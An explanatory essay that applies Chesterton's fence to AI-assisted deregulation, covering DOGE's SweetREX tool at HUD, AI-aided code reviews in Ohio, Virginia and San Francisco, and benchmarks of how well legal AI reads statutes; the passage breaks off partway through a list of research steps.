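# Chesterton's Fence and the Use of AI to Cut Regulations and Reform Government

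## What does Chesterton's fence ask of someone who wants to repeal a rule?

Chesterton's fence is the principle that a reformer must learn why a rule or institution exists before removing it. The name comes from a parable that the English writer G. K. Chesterton published in 1929, and writers have since applied it to subjects such as family life, policing and trade. It became directly relevant to US regulation in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, built an AI tool to pick federal regulations for deletion. The principle requires more of reformers in some ways, and less in others, than its popular versions suggest.

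### The parable

The passage opens "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in Chesterton's book *The Thing* (page 35 of the London edition, according to Stafforini, *Chesterton's fence*). Two reformers come upon a fence or gate across a road. One sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. The other, whom Chesterton calls the more intelligent, refuses and sends the first away to think. If the first can come back and explain the fence's use, the second tells him, "I may allow you to destroy it" (Muehlenberg 2022, *On Chesterton's Fence*, transcribed from a printed copy).

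Both characters in the story are reformers, and neither is attached to the fence. One refuses to let the other clear it away because someone deliberately built it, expecting it to do some good. A passer-by who sees no point in it at all has therefore probably missed something. Failing to see a purpose reflects what the passer-by knows, and is only weak evidence that the fence has none.

Chesterton accepts that a reformer who knows a rule's history may remove it after concluding that its purposes were bad from the start, have become bad, or are "no longer served". He considers Joan of Arc the person most entitled to go without a skirt because she knew why women wore them. In his other example, a duchess who wants to play leapfrog should first work out "what principle or prejudice" she would be violating, and then go and play. By including "prejudice", Chesterton accepts that the purpose may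 be discreditable, and a reformer who discovers this has fulfilled the duty to inquire as fully as one who discovers a noble purpose.

Most people know Chesterton's fence as a one-line warning against taking down a fence before finding out why it was put up. Muehlenberg reports that John F. Kennedy was fond of the line and credited it to Chesterton, though the wording may not be Chesterton's. Listeners have to infer that the fence can come down once they know why it was put up, which may be why people so often mistake it for an argument against change.

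*Mowing down Chesterton's fences* (Puri, 2025), a column in Stanford's student newspaper, gives two reasons to find out what a fence is for before removing it, rather than removing it to see what happens. First, fences are harder to build than to tear down. Second, a fence that works well comes to look unnecessary, because people still notice the inconvenience but no longer see the harm it prevents. Puri's examples include vaccines, in a country where few people remember polio. But a useless fence looks useless too, so apparent pointlessness is weak evidence either way and a good reason to investigate.

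Chesterton had given another reason in *Heretics* (1905), in a story that Muehlenberg also reprints. A crowd pulls down a lamp-post. Some want electric light, some want the old iron, and some want darkness for their own purposes. They agree only on pulling it down, so they have to argue about what light is for after they have put it out.

### Three claims about a rule's purpose

People who cite Chesterton's fence to defend a rule tend to treat three claims as one: that the rule originally had a purpose, that this purpose still matters, and that the rule still serves it. Each claim requires a different kind of evidence.

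Suppose a regulation from the 1950s requires grain elevators to keep a paper log of dust inspections. The old files might show that the agency wrote it after a series of explosions, so that inspectors could tell who had skipped a check. Someone who wants to repeal the rule would still need accident statistics to find out whether grain dust kills people today, and engineers to judge whether paper logs help now that sensors can measure dust continuously. That person could reasonably conclude that the rule had a good purpose and that the purpose is as pressing as ever, but that the rule should be repealed because paper logs no longer serve it.

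Chesterton presumes only that the rule very probably had a purpose when somebody made it. The parable doesn't imply that the purpose was good, that it has lasted or that the fence still achieves it. A reformer has to look into all of this, because nobody can establish from old files alone that a purpose has gone bad or is no longer served. Chesterton also says the reformer must come back able to see the *use* of the fence, in the present tense, which includes uses its builders never planned. For example, lenders may have written their contracts around a rule that was made for a different purpose.

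This puts a fairly light burden of proof on the reformer, who has to find the rule's purpose and say what has become of it. Chesterton doesn't ask for proof that the fence does harm, or that life without it will be better. In practice the burden tends to grow. Patheos' *Chesterton's Fence and Frost's Wall* recalls a conservative mentor who cited the parable and held that the burden of proof lay with innovators. The essay respects this as a general rule but describes it as maddening to live with, because the standard of proof kept getting harder to meet and the definition of an innovation kept shifting.

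Chesterton's fence becomes an appeal to tradition, which is a fallacy, when someone treats a rule's age as proof of its merit. That argument assumes that the rule was right when people adopted it and that the original reasons still hold, and Chesterton leaves both questions open. His parable doesn't depend on the fence's age, since somebody also had a reason for a fence that went up last week, and that reason will be easier to find. One way to distinguish the two arguments is to ask the rule's defender what discovery would justify repeal. Someone applying Chesterton's test can answer, but someone appealing to tradition can't, because the rule only gets older.

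### The objection from accumulation

Even when applied honestly, the principle faces a serious difficulty because governments can make rules faster than anyone can trace their purposes. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the standing rules of US agencies, runs to about 200 volumes, according to the Office of the Federal Register. If a rule must stay until somebody has explained it, every rule whose purpose has been forgotten becomes permanent, and the agencies that kept the worst records have the rules that are hardest to repeal. Chesterton's essay invites this strict reading when it concludes that people who cannot see the use of the family had much better preserve it. A bad rule also keeps wasting people's money and time during the search for its purpose.

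The reply is that the duty to inquire can have a deadline and can vary with the stakes. US procedure already works this way. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), agencies generally give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed change, and may allow 180 days or more for a complex one. For routine matters, an agency can issue a "direct final rule", which takes effect on a set date unless someone submits a substantive objection. If someone does, the agency must withdraw the rule. When a rule is economically significant, a presidential order requires executive-branch agencies to weigh its costs against its benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*.

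A comment period also means the agency doesn't have to work out every purpose of a rule alone. It announces that it plans to repeal the rule, and anyone who knows what the rule prevents has a fixed time to say so.

This answers most of the objection but has drawbacks. An agency that scales its inquiry to the stakes has to guess the stakes before it knows the rule's purpose, and they are hardest to guess for rules that nobody can explain. It can fall back on rough signs, such as how many people a rule covers, how much money it moves and how hard it would be to restore. A deadline helps only if the people the rule protects are paying attention, and few tenants or patients read official notices. The reply also departs from the letter of the parable, because it lets a reformer remove a fence whose use nobody found, provided that somebody looked properly. That change seems sensible, since rules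 would otherwise become permanent through neglect, but it makes the decision depend heavily on the quality of the search.

### Where a federal rule's reasons are on record

For US federal regulations the search starts from an unusually good position, because the law makes agencies publish their reasons. Some background explains how.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. At the federal level, that legislature is Congress. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a statute, usually to fill in details that Congress left to the agency's expertise. A valid regulation binds the public and the courts as firmly as a statute does. An agency can repeal its own regulations but not statutes, so it cannot eliminate a rule that Congress has required it to have. The Code of Federal Regulations arranges these rules by subject into 50 titles, each divided into chapters, parts and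 sections. The section is the basic unit and is often a page or less.

Agencies usually make regulations through notice and comment, a procedure Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority. It then takes written comments from anyone interested, considers them, and issues a final rule, which generally cannot take effect for at least 30 days. The agency must base its decision on the evidence in the record, not on the number of comments for and against, according to the Office of the Federal Register's guide. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same procedure applies to repealing a rule. The act also gives any interested person the right to petition for a repeal, and a court can strike down a repeal that lacks a reasoned explanation.

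For Chesterton's purposes, the most important part of the act is its requirement that agencies include a "concise general statement" of the "basis and purpose" of each rule that goes through this procedure. That statement appears in the preamble, the explanation published with the rule in the *Federal Register*. A regulation titled *Preamble requirements*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code, requires agencies to write the preamble for a reader "who is not an expert in the subject area" and to summarise the circumstances that made the rule necessary. In the preamble to a final rule, the agency also sets out the facts it relied on, answers the main criticisms and explains why it rejected the alternatives. The legal scholar Kevin Stack considers the preamble the most authoritative source that agencies issue on what such a rule means (*Where to Find Authoritative Guidance on Regulatory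 Meaning*). His earlier article *Interpreting Regulations* notes that statutes, by contrast, often contain no enacted statement of purpose.

For most federal regulations, the agency explained its reasons in a preamble when it issued the rule. But the preamble isn't part of the regulatory text, so it doesn't appear in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to Regulation Writers' *Glossary of Regulatory Jargon*. Someone who starts from the Code has to follow a trail of citations to find out why a rule was made.

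The Office of the Federal Register's tutorial uses section 514.117 of title 21, on new animal drugs, as an example. A source note under the section leads to the *Federal Register* of March 5, 1998, where the Food and Drug Administration published the final rule with its preamble. A final preamble typically cites the proposal, in this case from May 8, 1997, and explains what the statute requires. The Animal Drug Availability Act, which became law on October 9, 1996, required the agency to write regulations within a fixed time. Tracing a recent rule like this one might take an afternoon. Older rules are harder to trace because the note at the head of a part of the Code gives the date when the agency last published that part in full. It may therefore lead to a reorganisation that took place decades after the agency first gave its reasons.

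Even a perfect preamble explains only why the agency wanted the rule at the time of publication and what it expected the rule to do. It cannot show whether the problem has since gone away or whether the rule worked. Readers also have some reason to be cautious about the reason the agency gives. Writing on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, a reviewer of Stack's work describes the dominant view that a preamble's main purpose is to justify the rule well enough to survive in court. An agency writing with a judge in mind may give its most defensible reason and leave out the bargain that actually produced the rule.

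Other records can fill some of the gaps. If Congress ordered the agency to act, the reasons may be in the statute's legislative history (hearings, committee reports and debates). The public comments show who wanted a particular exemption and what they feared without it. If a court ordered the rule, the ruling may explain more than the preamble does.

Sometimes nobody wrote the reason down. In a 2014 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found that some preambles omit the statement of purpose the act requires. Rules from before 1946 predate that requirement. The act also exempts whole classes of rule from notice and comment, including rules on military and foreign affairs, agency personnel, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. An agency can also skip the procedure for "good cause",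 such as an emergency, if it briefly explains why. In such cases, the purpose may be known only to the staff who drafted or enforced the rule. Departments must list a contact's name and telephone number in the preamble, but the contact for a rule from 1980 has very likely retired.

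## How did DOGE's AI tool choose regulations to cut, and what came of it?

WIRED published the first public account of the tool in April 2025. Christopher Sweet, a third-year student of economics and data science at the University of Chicago, was working for DOGE at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), comparing its regulations with the statutes behind them. Sweet had produced a spreadsheet with about a thousand rows in which AI had flagged possible overreach and suggested replacement wording. Staff in the public housing office had to review the recommendations and justify any objections, according to the WIRED text quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE Put a College Student in Charge of Using AI*. One HUD source told WIRED that the idea sounded crazy, but liked that real people were confirming the changes.

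In July 2025 The Washington Post obtained DOGE slides, dated July 1, that laid out a far larger plan. A "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" would review roughly 200,000 federal regulations and select about 100,000 to delete, mostly because no statute still required them, according to the Post's text in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that agencies would finish their lists by September 1 and DOGE would then combine them into one "delete list". The work would end on January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. DOGE chose the 50 percent figure before most agencies had received any training on the tool, so the figure seems to be at least as much a target as a finding.

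The slides also claimed that the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks, more than a hundred per working day, and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that AI had recently reviewed hundreds, perhaps more than a thousand, lines of regulation there.

In a passage quoted by Lambert in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, one anonymous person said the tool had made several errors. In a couple of places, it had misread the wording and reported that a regulation went beyond its statute when the regulation was correct. This is a single account and gives no error rate, but both mistakes it describes favoured deletion, and catching them took someone who knew the statute.

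In August 2025, WIRED reported that the software was called SweetREX. According to *The AI Top 10* (2025), a digest by the law firm Winston & Strawn, SweetREX ran on Google's AI models, and DOGE was piloting it at HUD, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department.

### What went into the tool

Far more detail emerged in 2026, when reporters wrote about HUD documents that Democracy Forward, a legal group critical of the administration, had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The group's page *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes an earlier batch of emails from May and June 2025, in which Scott Langmack circulated deregulation spreadsheets at HUD with instructions for reviewing them. At that point the group could only infer that AI had produced the spreadsheets. The later documents confirm this, because the same instructions appear in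 a collection headed *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*.

According to one slide in the collection, DOGE gave the model the statutes cited as authority for each section of a regulation and for the part that section belongs to. The software fetched them from the House of Representatives' online US Code, using the citations in the eCFR. The slide shows these inputs beside the text of a sample regulation, HUD's ethics rules for its employees.

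The slide lists no preambles, public comments, or evidence of what a regulation has done since it took effect. So the tool started from the Code, which doesn't include the agency's reasons, and went from there to the statute. Following a few other citations from the Code would have led to the preamble. A language model may have learned from some preambles in training, but that is a poor substitute for being given the right one.

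DOGE may have asked about the regulations' purpose in its prompt, which was more than 8,000 words long. The government withheld the prompt under Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and privileged material. It also withheld the contents of a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance".

### The nine criteria

DOGE gave the model nine criteria that it said it had derived from a presidential order and the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For four decades, under a doctrine called Chevron, courts had accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024).

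The order, Executive Order 14219 of February 19, 2025, gave agency heads 60 days to identify seven classes of regulation, in coordination with their DOGE team leads and the White House budget office (White House, *Ensuring Lawful Governance*, 2025). *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025), a compendium on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, lists the classes in full. Comparing them with DOGE's list shows where each criterion came from.

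| | The criterion covers a regulation that… | In the order? | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lacks a clear basis in the best reading of its statute | Yes | Legal |
| 2 | raises serious constitutional concerns | Yes | Legal |
| 3 | rests on an unlawful delegation of legislative power | Yes | Legal |
| 4 | addresses a major social, political or economic issue without clear authorisation | Yes | Legal |
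| 5 | seems to cost private parties more than the public gains | Yes | Policy |
| 6 | harms the national interest, for example by impeding innovation | Yes | Policy |
| 7 | unduly burdens small businesses or private enterprise | Yes | Policy |
| 8 | repeats the statute without adding anything | No | Drafting |
| 9 | classifies people by race, whatever the intent | No | Partly legal |

DOGE describes criteria 5, 6 and 7 as "high-level" policy. An administration is entitled to make such judgments, but they depend on facts. Applying criterion 5 requires knowing roughly what a regulation costs and what good it does. The input slide provides neither, so the model could only guess from the regulation's wording. DOGE promised a "basic economic impact" analysis for the later drafting stage, after staff had decided what to delete.

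Criterion 9 overlaps with constitutional law, but it doesn't include the courts' test of whether a racial classification is justified. Under criteria 1 and 8, a regulation is at risk if it goes beyond its statute or merely repeats it.

The bigger problem is that the spreadsheet's main column, "Statutorily Required", records only whether a statute requires a regulation, YES or NO. Many lawful regulations are ones Congress allowed an agency to make but didn't require. Suppose a statute lets HUD issue whatever rules it needs for safe public housing, and HUD requires yearly checks of smoke alarms. The correct finding is NO, because Congress never mentioned smoke alarms, but the rule is still legal. The Loper Bright opinion, reprinted in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*, recognises that the best reading of a statute may be that it "delegates discretionary authority to an agency". The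 decision concerns what an agency may do, and doesn't oblige anyone to repeal a rule that Congress left to the agency's discretion.

### One section's path through the spreadsheet

Each row of the spreadsheet is one section of a regulation, with a recommendation to keep it, delete it or delete part of it. DOGE's guide for HUD reviewers uses the example of section 1435.318 of the Agriculture Department's sugar programme, which sets penalties. Under paragraph (a), a processor that knowingly sells more sugar than its allocation owes the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body that finances farm programmes, three times the market value of the sugar involved. Paragraph (b) lets the corporation charge damages when a processor ends up with a surplus allocation because it supplied incomplete or wrong information. Paragraph (c) penalises growers who knowingly harvest too much cane.

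A reviewer begins with the "Statutorily Required" finding and chooses AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. EXCLUDE removes the section from the exercise, for instance because another rulemaking already covers it. If the section will be deleted, the review is almost over. The sugar section was evidently kept, because the guide uses it to illustrate the next step, which applies only to sections that staff are keeping.

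In that step, brackets mark the passages the tool proposes to cut, and in the example they appear to enclose paragraphs (a) and (b). A reviewer who wants to keep (b) enters its number in a column called "Elimination Reversal" and explains why it is essential, perhaps because processors would have less reason to report accurately without it. A reviewer who also wants to cut (c) enters it in a neighbouring column.

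The reviewer then recommends how to carry out the repeal. DOGE advised using a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comments first, for controversial changes and a direct final rule for routine ones. After the policy staff and a lawyer sign off, someone uploads the spreadsheet. The software then produces a marked-up copy of the regulation and drafts of both kinds of notice. The drafts include a preamble justifying the repeal, although the software had no preamble to draw on when it recommended the deletion.

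Lawyers edit the drafts and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. If the public comments, the software groups the comments by similar arguments. Staff choose which arguments belong in the final rule, and the software drafts it.

DOGE claimed that all this would cut the work by 93% and multiply output fifteenfold. Its table gives the average hours per section. Drafting the proposal, handling comments and drafting the final rule take 10 hours each without AI, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 hours with it. Those stages add up to 30 hours without AI and 1.2 hours with it, a saving of 96%. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* gives totals of 36 and 2.4 hours, which match the slide's 93% and fifteenfold figures. These totals are probably higher because they include the remaining stage, legal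 research, which would fall from 6 hours to 1.2.

FedScoop applies its totals to the review of 100,000 comments alone, but the comment column lists 12 minutes for that review. This is consistent with the "less than half an hour" reported by the Lever, whose article Jacobin republished as *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation*. The hours are DOGE's estimates. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the starting figures were "wildly incorrect" because reviewing comments often took weeks, even on rules the department was rushing.

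### Who had to give reasons

DOGE told reviewers that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". Reviewers didn't have to write anything to accept a deletion, but to keep a section that the tool had marked for deletion, they had to write about three or four sentences, ideally explaining why it was essential to the agency's mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of a programme. They needed to write only about one sentence to delete a section that the tool had recommended keeping.

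Chesterton placed the burden of proof on the reformer, but DOGE's process placed it on the people who wanted to keep a rule. A rule's purpose came up mainly when a staff member who happened to know it objected.

However, DOGE let staff make the final decision on every section. They could keep one that no statute required if they found it "necessary for another reason", which covers any good purpose, including one that the original drafters never thought of. Four sentences are also not much to ask of someone who knows why a rule exists. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which welcomes the project, praises DOGE's insistence that agency teams make all the decisions, but asks whether agencies will heed it in practice (*Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, 2025).

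The process is weakest when nobody on the team knows what a section is for. Chesterton would have the reformer find out before cutting it, but under DOGE's instructions the reviewer has nothing to write in the box, and the section is cut. At a hundred sections a day, few reviewers would have had time to look up an old preamble. DOGE also treated rewriting a section as a "last resort", though rewriting is the natural way to fix a rule like the grain-elevator log, whose purpose still matters but whose method is out of date.

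Public comments could make up for some of this, but the administration was also encouraging agencies to skip them. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 directed agencies to use the "good cause" exemption to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment. Guidance from the White House budget office in October repeated the instruction and set a presumption against public consultation requirements for deregulatory actions, according to Notice & Comment. If an agency skips public comment, the staff reviewing the spreadsheet may be the last people who can explain a rule before it is repealed.

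### Other agencies' reviews

Besides using SweetREX, the administration tried to speed up the review of rules by giving agencies a guide. On February 21, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, sent agency heads its *Policy Review Playbook* (2025). The playbook measures success by how many policies are reviewed, how many are rescinded or revised, and how many words are affected. Its covering email, released in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Policy Playbook Review* (2025), reports 36 policies rescinded or revised, totalling 100,286 words.

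GSA listed AI as a long-term step, to sort documents by topic, compare new executive orders with existing policies, identify conflicts and rank the actions to take. The tracking form has a field for whether the underlying authority "authorizes" or "mandates" each policy, a distinction that SweetREX's YES or NO column doesn't record. The form has no field for why the policy was adopted. In the playbook's sample dashboard, which uses the same totals as the email, reviewers had looked at 1,323 policies and decided that 920 needed no action. Many of these policies were internal documents rather than binding regulations, so they are only loosely comparable to the regulations DOGE estimated could be cut by half, but the responsible offices left well under half of them open to action.

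The Department of Veterans Affairs used AI more cautiously, to search its guidance documents for anything unlawful, against veterans' interests or inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The department's *WIRED question on VA use of AI* (2025), a release of internal emails from April 2025, describes AI narrowing more than 7,000 documents to a few hundred, which staff then read. A document flagged by the AI was not presumed to need cutting. Before the press office took credit for AI, one official wanted to be sure that staff hadn't ended up "having to do the searches manually", and a colleague confirmed that AI had helped to find the documents.

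The Transportation Department planned to use AI to write regulations. Attendees at a December 2025 demonstration told ProPublica that a presenter said Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. If agencies come to treat preambles as filler, future reformers will find it harder to learn why today's rules exist.

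### Results by late 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a specific repeal to SweetREX. A source familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the *Federal Register* shows whether HUD changed any rule on the tool's recommendation. HUD didn't answer questions about whether it had deployed the tool, which isn't in the department's public inventory of AI uses. The claim about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is based on DOGE's slides.

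HUD has applied similar reasoning. In April 2026 it announced that it had withdrawn eight fair housing guidance documents, effective the previous September. To stay in force, each document had to be "statutorily prescribed", consistent with the law, and likely to reduce compliance burdens, according to Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026). Agencies often issue guidance that no statute requires, so the first test alone could eliminate much of it. The law firm's account doesn't mention AI, and an official could apply such a test without it.

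The White House budget office reported 646 completed deregulatory actions across the government by the end of October 2025, with savings of about $211.8 billion. One action can delete many sections, so this count isn't directly comparable with DOGE's goal of cutting 100,000 regulations, but meeting that goal would have required each action to remove an average of about 155. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found that most actions were relatively minor and affected small groups of people or companies. It identified at least 17 through March 18, 2026 that the government classed as economically significant, meaning an expected effect of at least $100 million.

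The administration's 2026 regulatory plan lists 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 in the 2025 plan, and OIRA projected savings of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. Most of that sum may come from the EPA's withdrawal of its endangerment finding, the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. The EPA estimates that the withdrawal will save more than $1.3 trillion. More than three dozen states and localities are challenging it in court.

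## Can AI revise whole legal codes, and can it tell what a rule is for?

Ohio, Virginia and San Francisco have made large cuts to their codes with some help from AI. Officials in all three used AI only to suggest cuts and decided themselves which ones to make. AI's contribution varied widely from place to place.

### How much of the cutting AI did

In 2020, Ohio's lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, let agencies start using RegExplorer, a Deloitte program, to find duplicate and outdated passages in the state's 17 million words of regulations. In *AI Can Be a Force for Deregulation* (2025), Husted says the state is "on track" to remove five million words, or about a third. Two months later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Use AI to Identify Unnecessary Regulations* (2025) described the five million words as already removed. According to *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues,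 2026), a Stanford study of obsolete law, the state's 2024 report counted only about 2.3 million words and 930 rules removed since 2023.

Most of those 930 rules were easy to find. Ho and colleagues report that 517 governed instant lottery games that nobody in Ohio plays any more, and 179 were duplicative horse-racing rules. Nearly all the deleted words came from university policies and building and fire codes that other bodies publish. The Lottery Commission helped pick out the lottery rules, and it presumably knew which games it had ended. Agencies also seem to have found the most useful changes themselves, such as letting the tax department replace 600,000 pieces of certified mail a year with electronic messages. RegExplorer predates modern language models and works with keywords, citation maps and groups of similar sections. The federal health department used it in 2019 and found about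 300 broken citations, and the department's edits mostly corrected references.

Cuts like these easily pass Chesterton's test, because anyone can see what the rules of a lottery game were for and that the game has ended.

Husted, by then a US senator, announced a bill in March 2025 that would extend the method to federal regulations. Each year, AI would pick out old or repetitive passages in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the agency that issued each one would decide whether to keep it. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted Congress to start without waiting for the bill. It suggested giving committees AI tools and asking the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to look for regulations that are outdated or conflict with statutes.

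Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a 25% cut in regulatory requirements in 2022, and coordinators at 66 agencies spent about three years reviewing the code by hand. Executive Order 51 added "agentic" AI, software that can carry out multi-step tasks on its own, only in July 2025. The governor's office said the AI would "flag any areas in which the regulation contradicts the statute", find redundancies and mark wording to streamline, according to Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations*. Agency staff reviewed the results.

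Even supporters such as Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) acknowledge, in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, that much of Virginia's reduction came before the AI. Ho and colleagues go further and say that manual review had essentially met the target by then. Tanner Jones, who runs Vulcan Technologies, the startup that conducted the pilot, gives a similar account. In *The AI bull case for the republic*, Jones and McLaughlin (2025) describe a 26.8% reduction as the success that the order "builds on". Virginia's regulatory office later gave a figure of about 35%. If the two figures measure the same thing, AI could account for at most about eight of those 35 points. Outsiders can't check even that, because Vulcan hasn't published its method.

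San Francisco provides better evidence that AI can make a reform possible. Ho and colleagues worked with the City Attorney's Office and used STARA, a legal search tool from their laboratory, to list every report that the city's laws require departments to write. STARA searched about 16 million words of codes and resolutions and returned 528 reports. City attorneys then asked the responsible departments about each one that an ordinance could change. In July 2026 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 7 to 4 to delete or consolidate 174 of them. It had already restored some others that the first draft would have cut. The city attorney said the office would never have undertaken the project without STARA. Stanford researchers have since searched 500 million words of state statutes for similar requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades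 of Red Tape* (2026).

### Law as software

The entrepreneur Aron Ping D'Souza made a bolder proposal shortly before DOGE began work. In *Peter Thiel-backed entrepreneur says DOGE should use AI*, D'Souza (2024) borrows the word "refactor" from programming, where it means restructuring code to make it cleaner and easier to understand without changing what it does. AI would search court proceedings, legal filings and agency rulings for laws that nobody cites, and mark them as "dead code". D'Souza accepts that a dormant law may still matter and would have legal experts review everything the AI marks.

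Old legal codes resemble old programs in that both accumulate patches, exceptions and cross-references. Chaudhri and colleagues liken the build-up of regulations to "technical debt", the maintenance burden that programmers create when they solve problems one at a time.

But a programmer who refactors can run a test suite, which is a set of automatic checks that run the program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. If the change breaks something the tests cover, the programmer usually finds out within minutes. A legal code has no test suite, so when a repeal removes a protection, people may discover the loss only after an accident years later, and may never connect the accident with the repeal.

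"Dead code" also means something different in law. A programmer can often show from a program's structure that a piece of code never runs. But a law that no court cites may be in use every day, because citation counts mostly measure how often people argue about a law. If every restaurant obeys a ban on blocking fire exits, the ban is working but produces no lawsuits, so it looks dead. A rule for emergencies also looks dead until there is an emergency.

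Lawmakers could build a partial substitute for a test suite. Chaudhri and colleagues describe how computer scientists turned parts of the British Nationality Act into executable logical rules in the 1980s. A drafter could use rules like these to run thousands of invented cases through the old and new wording of a law and see which outcomes changed. This would catch accidental changes when someone rewrites precise rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. It would help much less with a repeal, which is supposed to change outcomes, because the drafter would learn which cases come out differently but not whether anyone gets hurt. Programmers use "refactoring" to mean rewriting code without changing what it does. DOGE's plan to delete half of all federal regulations was never refactoring in that sense, so the term is no reassurance that the plan would be safe.

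### Reading what a rule says

All these plans depend on AI reading law correctly. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) tested this with LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions and answers. The answers come from a comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes lawyers at the US Labor Department about six months to update. One question is whether people in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

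Hariri and Ho tested five models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3) on yes-or-no questions, including extra ones they wrote from the same tables. They report 68% accuracy for the best model, though their detailed results include one Gemini set-up that reached 72%.

The models did much better when given the text of the law. For each question, a search program retrieved up to five sections of state statutes or regulations, which raised average accuracy from 54% to 66% and the average F1 score by 0.18, to 0.67. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true yeses that it finds. Recall improved most. The models overlooked far fewer provisions, but they still often answered yes because of a provision that didn't apply.

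In one error, Gemini misstated how Colorado and federal law define an employer. Both cover anyone who employed at least one person on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, although the two laws use nearly the same words. The Labor Department's table shortens the federal test to "20 weeks", which may have contributed to the error. A legislator who trusted Gemini's answer could try to harmonise two rules that already match.

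*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer systems on 1,647 yes-or-no questions: STARA and the AI survey tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell to lawyers. The table compares their results with the 2025 averages.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 models without the legal text | 54% | 45% | 52% |
| 2024 models with retrieved text | 66% | 57% | 81% |
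| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Judging by the error counts, the official answer was no for about 60% of the questions, so a program that always answered no would have done about as well as Westlaw's tool. The researchers had to cut most of the background to fit that tool's limit of 300 characters per query.

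The last row reflects a check of all 181 cases in which STARA reported a provision that the Labor Department's lawyers hadn't listed. The researchers concluded that STARA was right in 135 of them. For example, it found five states with self-employment assistance programmes, or laws authorising them, that were missing from the official list. The researchers didn't recheck the commercial tools' errors as fully, so the 92% isn't comparable with those tools' scores. Some of the researchers had also helped to build STARA. Still, STARA found 135 omissions in a survey that took specialist lawyers six months, so it reads statutes well enough to be useful, at least in this area of law.

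Much of the improvement seems to come from how STARA prepares each provision before a language model evaluates it. STARA attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent sections that a lawyer would look up. The full test takes days to run, whereas the commercial tools are marketed as producing 50-state surveys in minutes. General models have also improved greatly since 2024, so the scores of the five that Hariri and Ho tested are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

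The remaining errors matter more in some uses than in others. In San Francisco, a missed provision meant that one unnecessary report survived. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of provisions, and misses like these would do more harm in a tool like DOGE's. Such a tool recommends deleting whatever no statute requires, so missing a provision can lead it to recommend deleting a rule that a statute does require.

### Tracing why a rule exists

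A model could answer every LaborBench question correctly and still be unable to explain why some states let people keep benefits paid to them by mistake. *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (2023) came a little closer by having GPT-4 draft explanations of how courts had interpreted terms in statutes, but those explanations also concern what the terms mean. Neither test measures whether an AI can find out what a rule is for.

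Much of the work would suit AI, though. Suppose the imaginary grain-elevator regulation, which requires a paper log of dust inspections, has a paragraph exempting small elevators. An AI could investigate the exemption in five steps.

1. It compares past editions of the Code to find out when the paragraph first appeared, which may be decades after the rest of the section.
2. It reads the preambles to the proposed and final versions of the rule that added it. If the exemption appears only in the final version, somebody probably asked for it during the comment period.
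3. It searches the comments for that request. A letter from a growers' association might explain that small elevators have nobody on site at night to fill in a log.
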